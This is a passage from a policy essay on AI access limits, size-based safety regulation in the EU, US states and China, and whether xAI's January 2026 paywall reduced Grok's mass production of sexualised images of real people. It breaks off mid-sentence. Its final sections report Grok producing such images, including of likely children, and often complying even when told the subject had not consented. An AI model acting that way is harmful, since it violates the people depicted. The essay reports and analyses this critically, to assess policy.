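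Later that month the company apologised for three mistakes: unclear rules, a rollout that was too slow, and a badly designed upgrade for existing users (Zhong, *Zhipu apologises for three GLM 5 missteps unveils compensation plan*). Zhipu explained that its capacity had not kept up with traffic, so it had opened GLM-5 to the Max, Pro and Lite tiers in turn. By the time of the apology, all Max subscribers had access, and Pro subscribers could face limits at busy times. Lite subscribers would get access gradually after the Chinese New Year, and only outside peak hours. Zhipu offered refunds to Lite and Pro subscribers. The new plans had meanwhile sold out despite their higher prices, according to a Taiwanese news report, udn's *陸AI大模型智譜就GLM Coding Plan出問題致歉 並推補償方案*.

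A company that had staged access for safety would be unlikely to apologise for going too slowly. Zhipu's publication of GLM-5's weights on 12 February is stronger evidence that safety was not the reason for the limits. Anyone with enough hardware could run the model without Zhipu's supervision, while Lite subscribers, whose use Zhipu could have monitored, were still waiting for access.

In June, Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to all three tiers on the same evening, so the tier-by-tier order in February was not a standing policy. The June announcement, reposted as *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026), said that the API would follow the next week. Since Zhipu scheduled that gap in advance, it might have delayed the GLM-5.4 API in November anyway.

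Zhipu ended its limit on subscriptions and reopened sales on 31 July, citing the growth of its infrastructure (吕, 2026, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*). By then it had also set up a large data centre that used only Chinese chips.

Prices did not fall when the shortage eased. Zhipu's new plan measured usage in tokens and charged the much higher Pro price, although subscribers also got a better model. Zhipu still had reason to manage demand at busy times. It promised existing subscribers in *老用户权益说明* (2026) that it would count usage at off-peak rates all weekend. But it also had an obvious interest in the revenue. Its open-platform and API business brought in 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*.

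### Grok's paid tiers

xAI planned to charge for Grok from the start. When the first testers got access in November 2023, Musk announced that all subscribers to X's Premium+ plan would get the chatbot once it left "early beta", according to Engadget's *xAI’s ‘Grok’ chatbot will be available to X Premium+ subscribers only* (2023). The plan cost $16 a month.

The rollout to American subscribers began in December, and the longest-standing subscribers got priority, according to BusinessGhana's *X begins rolling out Grok its rebellious chatbot to subscribers*. Musk called Grok a beta and warned of "many issues at first", according to TechCrunch (2023), but he expected to admit all English-speaking subscribers about a week later, followed by Japanese ones. Long-standing customers are not obviously safer users, and a week was little time to find and fix the issues he expected.

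X needed the money from subscriptions. McKay, in *X's AI Chatbot Grok Now Available to All Premium+ Subscribers*, pointed out that advertisers were leaving the social network and that Grok gave people a reason to buy X's most expensive plan.

xAI repeated the pattern with Grok 3 in February 2025, but much faster. At first only Premium+ subscribers could use the model, and X raised the plan's price from $22 to $40 a month at the same time, as Holguin, in *xAI launches Grok 3 for X's Premium+ subscribers*, reported. Within days, xAI opened Grok 3 to everyone. Musk said it would be free "for a short time", and Engadget's *xAI's Grok 3 is available for free to everyone* (2025) reported that paying users kept larger allowances and got some features early. xAI's own announcement said the model was free "until our servers melt", according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk’s xAI says ‘world’s smartest’ Grok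 3 available for free*. It was a joke, but the limit it named was computing power.

The motive is less clear for a restriction in March 2026, when Grok stopped answering non-subscribers who asked it questions in public posts on X. Futurism suggested that xAI might be cutting costs before SpaceX sold shares to the public, or trying to control a chatbot that kept embarrassing the company. The second suggestion is plausible because xAI had limited Grok's image tool on X to subscribers in January, after people used it to make nude pictures of real people.

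By October the commercial purpose was plain. *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), from SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, describes a single subscription covering Grok, the coding tool Cursor and X. It has a limited free plan and four paid plans, from $8 to $200 a month. The $200 plan costs 25 times as much as the $8 plan but includes 50 times as much usage, so the heaviest users pay half as much per unit. A company desperate for processors would be unlikely to offer its heaviest users such a discount, so the subscription fits the revenue motive much better than the shortage motive.

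### Does access follow price or risk?

The order in which people get access and the reasons for delays help to separate the sceptics' explanation from the safety one. A developer that stages access for safety is likely to admit lower-risk users or uses first, and sometimes to delay the next group because of a safety finding. One that is rationing computing power or selling subscriptions is likely to admit its highest-paying customers first and the rest when it has room.

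| Case | Order of access | What decided when access widened |
|---|---|---|
| GLM Coding Plan, January 2026 | Existing subscribers kept access; most new ones had to wait | More computing power |
| GLM-5, February 2026 | Most expensive tier first, though anyone could download the weights | Computing power |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Selected partners first; verified users only for the riskiest functions | A planned safety delay of about two weeks for the weights |
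| Grok, late 2023 | Invited testers, then top-tier subscribers, longest-standing first | A timetable by country and language |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | Top-tier subscribers, then everyone | xAI's decision to offer it free, within days |
| X Subscription, October 2026 | Everyone, with more usage for those who pay more | Payment |

Only GLM-5.3 looks much like a release staged for safety. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Zhipu left the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions out of ordinary subscriptions and reserved them for verified users, whom it would admit through a "trusted access" programme. But Zhipu announced roughly how long it would delay the weights before it had finished the assessment, so GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence on the second question. The evidence would have been stronger if the assessment had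 led Zhipu to delay the weights further or withhold them.

Anthropic, a much larger company, is a useful comparison. According to The Standard, it offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, while Fable 5 was essentially the same model with cybersecurity safeguards. Members of the public could not pay more to get the version without safeguards. Anthropic therefore gave up sales to customers it had not vetted, though it may also have enjoyed the publicity, as the cynics suspect.

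The test cannot distinguish a developer whose models pass every safety check from one that never checks, because neither delays a release over safety. Commercial and safety motives can also lead to the same decision, since the most capable model is often both the most valuable and the most dangerous. Xataka notes that Zhipu published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the day the model launched. A company worried about misuse could be expected to do this, but so could one protecting sales of its best product.

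### When a shortage protects people anyway

Supporters of gradual release can reply that the motive for limiting access doesn't matter much. A developer that admits few people because it has few servers still exposes few people to any flaw it missed.

In the worked example, the developer has 1,000 processors, generates replies at 50 tokens a second and can handle about 5.5 million exchanges a day. If one exchange in a million ends in harm, as in the earlier example of advice about medicines, there can be at most about 5.5 cases a day, whatever the developer's reasons for the limit. A developer with ten times as many processors could cause about 55.

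This reply fails if people can get the model another way, as they could with GLM-5.

Charging more does not necessarily reduce total use either. A subscriber on SpaceXSI's $200 plan can use as much computing power as 50 people on the $8 plan, so if one such customer replaces 50 lighter users, the number of exchanges may not fall. Fewer people then rely on the chatbot's advice, but the remaining users can still do as much harm to others with it.

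The reply also fails when capacity grows faster than the developer learns, because a limit that depends on servers ends when more servers arrive, even if nobody has reviewed the logs. In the earlier example, the first harm among 10,000 users took 20 days on average to appear. xAI limited Grok 3 to subscribers for only a few days, so in a group of that size, a flaw that rare could easily have gone unnoticed before everyone got access.

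A developer could keep the limit in place until it finished a safety review. But renting 1,000 H200 processors costs about $29,000 a day at SemiAnalysis' lowest price, so leaving them idle for a two-week review would cost about $410,000, plus lost subscription revenue. The developer could reduce that loss by running safety tests on the processors during the review.

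## Whether safety duties should depend on a developer's size

Delaying a launch for a safety review means paying for idle processors and losing subscription revenue, so a small developer may skip the review unless a law requires it. Lawmakers and their advisers disagree about whether to require it. Some would exempt small companies because compliance costs weigh more heavily on them. Others think duties should depend on what a model can do and how many people use it, whoever made it. A third group would write special rules only for the few companies that spend the most on AI.

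The laws in force in December 2026 mix these ideas, and a developer can have many duties under one law and none under another.

### The case for sparing small developers

Much of the cost of obeying a safety law is fixed. Even a small company needs someone to read the law, write the documents and answer the regulator's letters. If that takes one full-time employee, that is about 7% of Chai's staff and less than 0.1% of Zhipu's. Such a law therefore gives large companies an advantage, even if nobody intended it.

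In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, recalls telling EU policymakers that the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems were disproportionate for small companies. ACT would be expected to object on its members' behalf, but EU lawmakers agreed with part of the complaint. In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the European Parliament and Council wrote that companies that have just outgrown the official definition of "small" face administrative burdens similar to those of small companies. They wanted to make it easier for a growing company to cross that line.

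Supporters of an exemption can also argue that small developers rarely build the most dangerous models. For years, the most capable models came from the companies that used the most computing power. As Caputo (2025) explains, regulators could monitor those companies' computing resources, roughly predict what their next models would be able to do, and leave other developers alone. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, similarly gives "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as one of its purposes (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

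The fixed-cost argument is strong for duties that take months of expert work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. It is much weaker for cheap duties such as publishing an email address for safety complaints, which costs a company with 15 employees almost nothing.

The argument about danger is also getting weaker. Caputo points to growing evidence that developers no longer improve their models mainly by making the first stage of training bigger. If models can gain dangerous abilities with less computing power, regulators can learn less about them from a developer's computing budget.

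### The case for following abilities and reach

The formula for expected harm does not include staff size or revenue. A flaw in Chai's chatbot would reach just as many people if the company had 15,000 employees. If anything, a small staff makes the harm greater, because fewer people can find and fix a problem.

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants the US Congress to direct CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to define frontier models by the abilities that make them risky and to update the definition as the technology changes. A small developer's model that could carry out a serious cyberattack would then count as a frontier model, just as a large developer's would.

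California's legislature conceded part of this argument in SB 53. It noted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation might then be needed.

A rule that ties safety duties to a model's abilities is hard to write. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that experts still disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying abilities, such as a tendency to deceive. These abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if a developer takes on new duties only when someone finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one.

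That last problem is worst for small developers, because often nobody else is checking their models either. Government testers can help, as CAISI and its British counterpart did when they tested Kimi K3, but they can't test every model.

A chatbot's reach is easier to measure, since the company hosting it can count its accounts. But reach indicates the risk of accidents better than the risk of deliberate misuse, and a law based only on user numbers would not cover a dangerous model with few users.

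### The case for regulating the largest companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than on the model or its use. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they leave open whether the duties should be light, such as publishing test results, or as strict as those for nuclear power plants.

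Critics of size-based duties object mainly to the training-compute threshold. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it has more time to "think" before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although it had almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, the threshold California was then considering. A law based on that threshold would have exempted o1-mini while covering larger models that were worse at programming.

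Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a run that crashed. They also ask what happens when a model above the compute limit helps design a more efficient one below it. Two states could answer these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the limit.

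They also criticize rules based on how people use AI. Their example is a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. They think an employer might have needed a written assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

Companies change more slowly than models, and legislators understand a spending limit better than a count of arithmetic operations. Regulating the company also covers risks that don't come from any single model, such as a rival government stealing its training methods or an employee sabotaging its safety systems unnoticed. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with American financial regulation, which often depends on the size of the institution because financial products change too quickly to regulate one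 at a time.

A company might try to avoid these duties by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

They say less about dangerous models from companies below the limit. If such models became common, they write, rules for the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

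A $1 billion threshold for annual research and development spending leaves a serious gap. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu spent at a rate of about $620 million a year, yet it says that its GLM-5.3 model comes close to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests. If that is even roughly true, a company can be near the frontier in a dangerous field without spending enough to count as large.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would set a lower spending threshold and keep the compute threshold. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute figure regularly and eventually adopt a definition based on models' abilities. These changes would fix some of the problems with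 a compute threshold, but the spending threshold would still exempt a small developer with a dangerous model.

### What the EU requires of every model provider

The EU AI Act comes closest to basing duties on a model's abilities and reach. It applies some duties to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute for language models, so almost any company that trains its own chatbot model from scratch is a provider.

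Each provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" under the law.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could start enforcing them only on 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties took effect, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

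The extra duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then test the model for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, explain what this means for companies that sign the Code:

- Qualified outside evaluators test each new model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe.
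- Evaluators should have enough time before release, with at least 20 business days recommended.
- The company reports a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach within five and a death within ten.

The 10²⁵ compute threshold creates only a presumption. A provider above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one. The Commission can consider the model's abilities and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A small developer with a popular model could therefore owe the full set of duties. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law as chips and training methods improve.

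### What the Digital Omnibus changed for smaller firms

The EU's amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. They extended several concessions for small and medium-sized companies to "small mid-caps", which ACT describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. Chai would probably fit within those limits despite its millions of users, but Zhipu has too many employees.

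Companies in these groups can submit simplified technical documentation, and regulators must consider their size when judging their quality management. But both concessions apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general chatbot doesn't normally count as high-risk, so the concessions do little for the developers discussed here. The duties for high-risk systems have also moved to December 2027 at the earliest, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

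The AI Act's lower cap on fines for smaller companies is more useful. For the worst violations, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a smaller one. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, that reduces the maximum from €35 million to €7 million.

The amendments also prohibit anyone from putting an AI system on the EU market if it is intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers a system that foreseeably produces such images because its developer did not build in reasonable safeguards. Small companies are not exempt, since they can do as much harm with such a tool as large ones.

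Cuatrecasas describes another change that may help small chatbot developers. If the same company makes both the model and the chatbot, the EU's AI Office is in most cases the only authority that supervises the chatbot under the act, so the company doesn't have to deal with a separate regulator in each country.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

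Both laws define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They define a "large frontier developer" as one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control. The New York column below follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

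| Developer | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing | Nothing |
| A model above 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue of $500 million or less | A short report at each launch; critical incidents reported within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protection for whistleblowers | The same report and ban on misleading statements; critical incidents reported within 72 hours |
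| A model above 10²⁶ FLOP, revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus a published safety framework that the company must follow; summaries of its risk assessments at each launch; regular reports on risks from internal use; an anonymous channel for staff concerns | All of the above, plus a more detailed framework; the same summaries and internal-use reports; a statement of ownership every two years; a share of the regulator's costs |

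In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

These laws address catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Harm from a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad advice about medicines, one at a time, would not qualify.

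The duties in the middle row are lighter than they may appear. The short report must give the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and restrictions on them. It doesn't have to mention any safety tests. Both states also reserve their main civil penalties, which start at up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a critical incident breaks the law, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it. In California, a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can still sue.

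Few companies are likely to be in that row, because crossing 10²⁶ FLOP is expensive. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million processor-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with investors but few customers could afford that, and it would avoid the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a company sooner if it spent enough on research.

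At the same price, a run that reaches the EU's threshold costs about $14 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Many small developers can afford that, so the EU's threshold matters much more to them than California's does.

SpaceXAI is an example of how a developer can outgrow these exemptions. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about five times the compute threshold for a frontier developer. The revenue test includes affiliates, so the whole SpaceX group's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

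Illinois passed a third law on the same pattern in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adds independent audits for large frontier developers from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the three laws as the basis for a national standard. The laws put nearly all their duties on large companies like OpenAI, which makes it less likely that OpenAI supports them to keep out small rivals.

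The federal government may still obstruct state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot overturn a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

California may also change its thresholds. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature would still have to pass any change, whereas the European Commission can adjust its threshold itself.

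### Rules that ignore the size of the company

Some laws apply based on what a product does. ZwillGen (2025) distinguishes state bills on frontier models from bills on particular uses of AI, such as companion chatbots and mental health treatment.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. The law has no minimum for compute, revenue or users, and it applies to the company that offers the chatbot, so a two-person business that runs a companion app on someone else's model has to comply.

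The company must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users at risk to crisis services and publish details of the procedure. If it knows a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, it must also report to the state every year. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the total could be large for an app with many users.

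These duties fit the risk better than a compute threshold would, because a lonely teenager can form an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The duties are also fairly cheap to start meeting, though responding well to a user in crisis takes more than a pop-up message.

China's rules depend on whether a service is open to the public. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion in mainland China has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, this covers public chatbots generally. Guidance from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. Registration is usually simpler for a company whose product uses a model that has already been through the process.

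Zhipu was among the first companies to get clearance, in August 2023, along with the far larger Baidu and ByteDance. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had cleared 346 services. That total is some evidence that a country can require an assessment of every public chatbot without limiting the market to a few very large companies, although it excludes companies that gave up or never applied. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because many of the assessment questions check whether a chatbot avoids content that the government forbids, and a model can pass them and still be very good at hacking.

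### Federal vetting in the United States

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before their public release. Participation is voluntary, and officials had not finished the details by late June, according to an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times as *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

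Under that description, most small developers have no safety duties. But the duties depend on how advanced the system is, so a small company that built an exceptionally capable model could have them too.

It might also doubt that "voluntary" is an accurate description. That month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 approved customers at the administration's request. Anthropic took two models offline after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. ARI is campaigning for a law to replace this system, but the two cases support its complaint.

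Unclear criteria are particularly hard on a small developer, which may have no lawyers in Washington and little money to cover its expenses while it waits. Leaving 1,000 rented H200 processors idle for 30 days would cost about $880,000 at the lowest rental price SemiAnalysis found. A large company can use its processors for other products in the meantime.

The administration is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. In Lawfare's version, it would write binding rules for all frontier developers under a government agency's supervision. Lawfare acknowledges the fear that industry would capture such a body and argues that careful design can prevent it. Capture would threaten small members most, since their largest competitors would help write the rules.

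### One developer under each law

Suppose a company with 60 employees and $40 million in revenue trains a chatbot model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the usual approximation, it used

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is 10% below the EU's line and about a tenth of California's. The company hosts the chatbot itself and offers it to the public in the EU, the United States and China.

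| Law | What the company owes | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for models | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission |
| EU rules for chatbots | Telling people they are talking to an AI, marking generated content and safeguards against banned sexual images | Nothing to do with the company's size |
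| SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law | Nothing | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| SB 243 | Notices, a suicide-prevention procedure and protections for children, if the chatbot can act as a companion | Limiting the chatbot to uses the law excludes, such as customer service |
| China's rules | A security assessment and a filing | Not serving the public in mainland China |
| The June 2026 order | Nothing compulsory | An exceptionally advanced model and a request from the government |

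The company is probably over the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the approximation puts it below. The approximation covers only the first stage of training, while the AI Act also counts later training and the production of artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from 2025 that later training takes 10 to 20% of the total. At 10%, this model would have used exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 20% it would have used about 1.13 × 10²⁵. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it had crossed the threshold or was going to.

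Even without later training, another 1.7 trillion tokens would have brought the model to the threshold. The extra text would hardly make the chatbot more dangerous, but the company's duties would go from writing documents to organising tests by outside experts. This gives a company with 60 employees a good reason to stop training early, or to improve the model in ways that are harder to count. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold limits how much the company can gain by doing so.

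A threshold this sharp would matter less if the developer of every public chatbot had a few cheap safety duties, such as reporting serious incidents and stating which dangerous abilities it had tested for. Heavier duties could then depend on a model's abilities and reach. The fixed-cost argument hardly applies to a one-page incident report, yet SB 53 wouldn't require this company to file one even if its model caused a catastrophe. The law does encourage reports about models below its threshold, but only from frontier developers.

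## Whether charging for access reduces misuse

A company that falls below every legal threshold may still find that people are misusing its chatbot. One of the quickest responses is to put the misused feature behind a paywall, which requires no new safety system and may bring in money.

Charging for access could reduce misuse because most people won't pay, so fewer can misuse the feature. Anyone who loses an account for abuse has to pay again to come back. A payment also leaves a record, which may help the company or the police find out who is behind an account.

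The best-documented test of whether charging for access reduces misuse came in January 2026, when xAI limited an image tool in Grok to subscribers. xAI was no longer a small developer, but a paywall works much the same way for developers of any size.

### The flood of images on X

X users can mention Grok's public account in a post and ask it to alter a picture, and Grok posts the result as a public reply. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research organisation AI Forensics, reports that people increasingly used Grok to undress others in photographs throughout December 2025. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and the requests multiplied. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized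 Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in The New York Times.

Users mostly mentioned Grok in replies to other people's posts. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the user had not written the original post.

Not all the images were sexual, and the published counts differ. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images of women, the other classified them as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. The reporters concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

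The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of all the images posted would be sexualised.

Both figures could be right. CCDH counted images of men and children as well as women, covered a slightly longer period, and used a broad definition that included anyone in swimwear or underwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at the requests, so it could not tell altered photographs of real people from entirely invented images. Some of the 3 million images may therefore not have victimized a real person.

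CCDH's estimate for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further errors. But CCDH looked only at images posted publicly on X (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026), so it missed any that people made privately in Grok's app.

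### What the paywall covered

Between 8 and 9 January, Grok began telling non-subscribers who asked for an image that the feature was for paying subscribers, and gave them a link to subscribe. The cheapest subscription that included the feature cost $8 a month.

The limit applied only to people who mentioned Grok in a post. Gold (2026), in *After ‘digital undressing’ criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok limits some image generation*, reported for CNN that any X user could still press an "edit image" button on a picture, and that Grok's separate app and website still made images for free. The Centre for Information Resilience reported in *Grok’d* that the website didn't ask for a login or bank card, and that users could pass its age check by ticking a box.

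Closing the public route still had some value, because Grok's replies appeared automatically under the victim's own post, where the victim and their followers would see them. Someone who made the same image in the app had to post it themselves.

The British government and the European Commission both objected. A spokesperson for the prime minister said that X had merely turned a tool for creating unlawful images into "a premium service", according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026). Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission did not want to see such images whether or not users had paid, according to the Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026). SpaceDaily reported that he wanted platforms to design their systems so that they could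 not produce illegal images.

Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said that it removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police where necessary, according to TechSpot. If users are responsible for misuse, a paywall makes sense because it should make those who break the law easier to find.

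The comparison with uploading is weak, though. A user who uploads a picture has already made it elsewhere, and the platform may not know what it shows. Grok received a written request, made the picture and then published it, so xAI could have refused before the picture existed. *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot* (Jones, 2026) reported that the Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X had done enough to limit such risks.

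### The blocks that applied to subscribers too

On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block also applied to paying users. ForkLog reported that X kept the paywall for other image requests to the account, hoping to hold abusers accountable. X's decision to add the block suggests that the paywall had not solved the problem.

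Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still alter pictures with the edit button the day after the block.

Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters journalists then tested the Grok chatbot with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They often told Grok that the person in the picture had not consented. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The second rate is lower, but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance. Refusing was clearly possible, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests every time.

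The journalists also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing the images in such large numbers. X had therefore reduced the most visible form of the abuse, although Grok would still make the images elsewhere.

### What the before-and-after figures can show

Sexualised replies seem to have become rarer as soon as the paywall began. The Associated Press reported a "noticeable decline" on 9 January, and EUobserver a "seeming decline", though both found that paying users were still getting sexualised images. Conger and colleagues wrote that the limit significantly reduced the number of images but gave no figure. The paywall is the most likely cause of the early drop, because X did not announce its block until five days later. Publicity about investigations may also have deterred some people.

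The best figures come from AI Forensics. Before the paywall, users with X's "verified" checkmark, which comes with a paid subscription, made 22% of the images people generated with Grok on X. Afterwards they made virtually all of them. The paywall therefore worked in the narrow sense that it stopped non-subscribers from getting images by mentioning Grok.

AI Forensics also found that about half the pictures in its late December sample contained people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, which AI Forensics took as a sign that X had added safeguards. That is a reasonable guess, because a paywall alone would change the share only if subscribers wanted different pictures from everyone else. But X may have switched on its block before announcing it, and the craze may have been fading anyway.

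None of these measurements separates the effect of the paywall from that of the blocks, or tracks how many people moved to the edit button or the app.

The 22% figure gives a rough upper limit on what the paywall could have achieved without attracting better-behaved users. If every non-subscriber had stopped and every subscriber had carried on as before, the number of images would have fallen by 78%. Genevieve Oh, a researcher whose count Nolan cites, found that Grok was posting about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour in early January. Assuming subscribers asked for the same mix of pictures as everyone else, a 78% cut would leave about 1,500 an hour, compared with an average of 79 an hour on the five other leading websites for such images.

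### Why losing 95% of users doesn't remove 95% of the harm

People who pay for a tool tend to use it more, so a paywall usually reduces the number of users more than the number of images generated.

Suppose an image tool has 100,000 users, and 5% of them pay. Each free user makes one image a day and each paying user makes ten. One image in ten is harmful, whoever makes it. The daily total is

(95,000 × 1 + 5,000 × 10) × 0.1 = 14,500 harmful images.

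If the developer now shuts out everyone who doesn't pay, 95% of the users disappear. The other 5% still make 5,000 harmful images a day, so the harm falls by only 66%. In general, if a share *p* of users pay and each of them uses the tool *k* times as much as a free user, the share of output that remains is

*pk* ÷ (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 10, that comes to 34%. Nobody outside xAI knows what share of Grok's image users were subscribers, but if it was 5%, the 22% figure would mean that each subscriber made, on average, about five times as many images as each other user.

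The 66% also assumes that people who lose access give up. Some may subscribe, and others may find a free way in:

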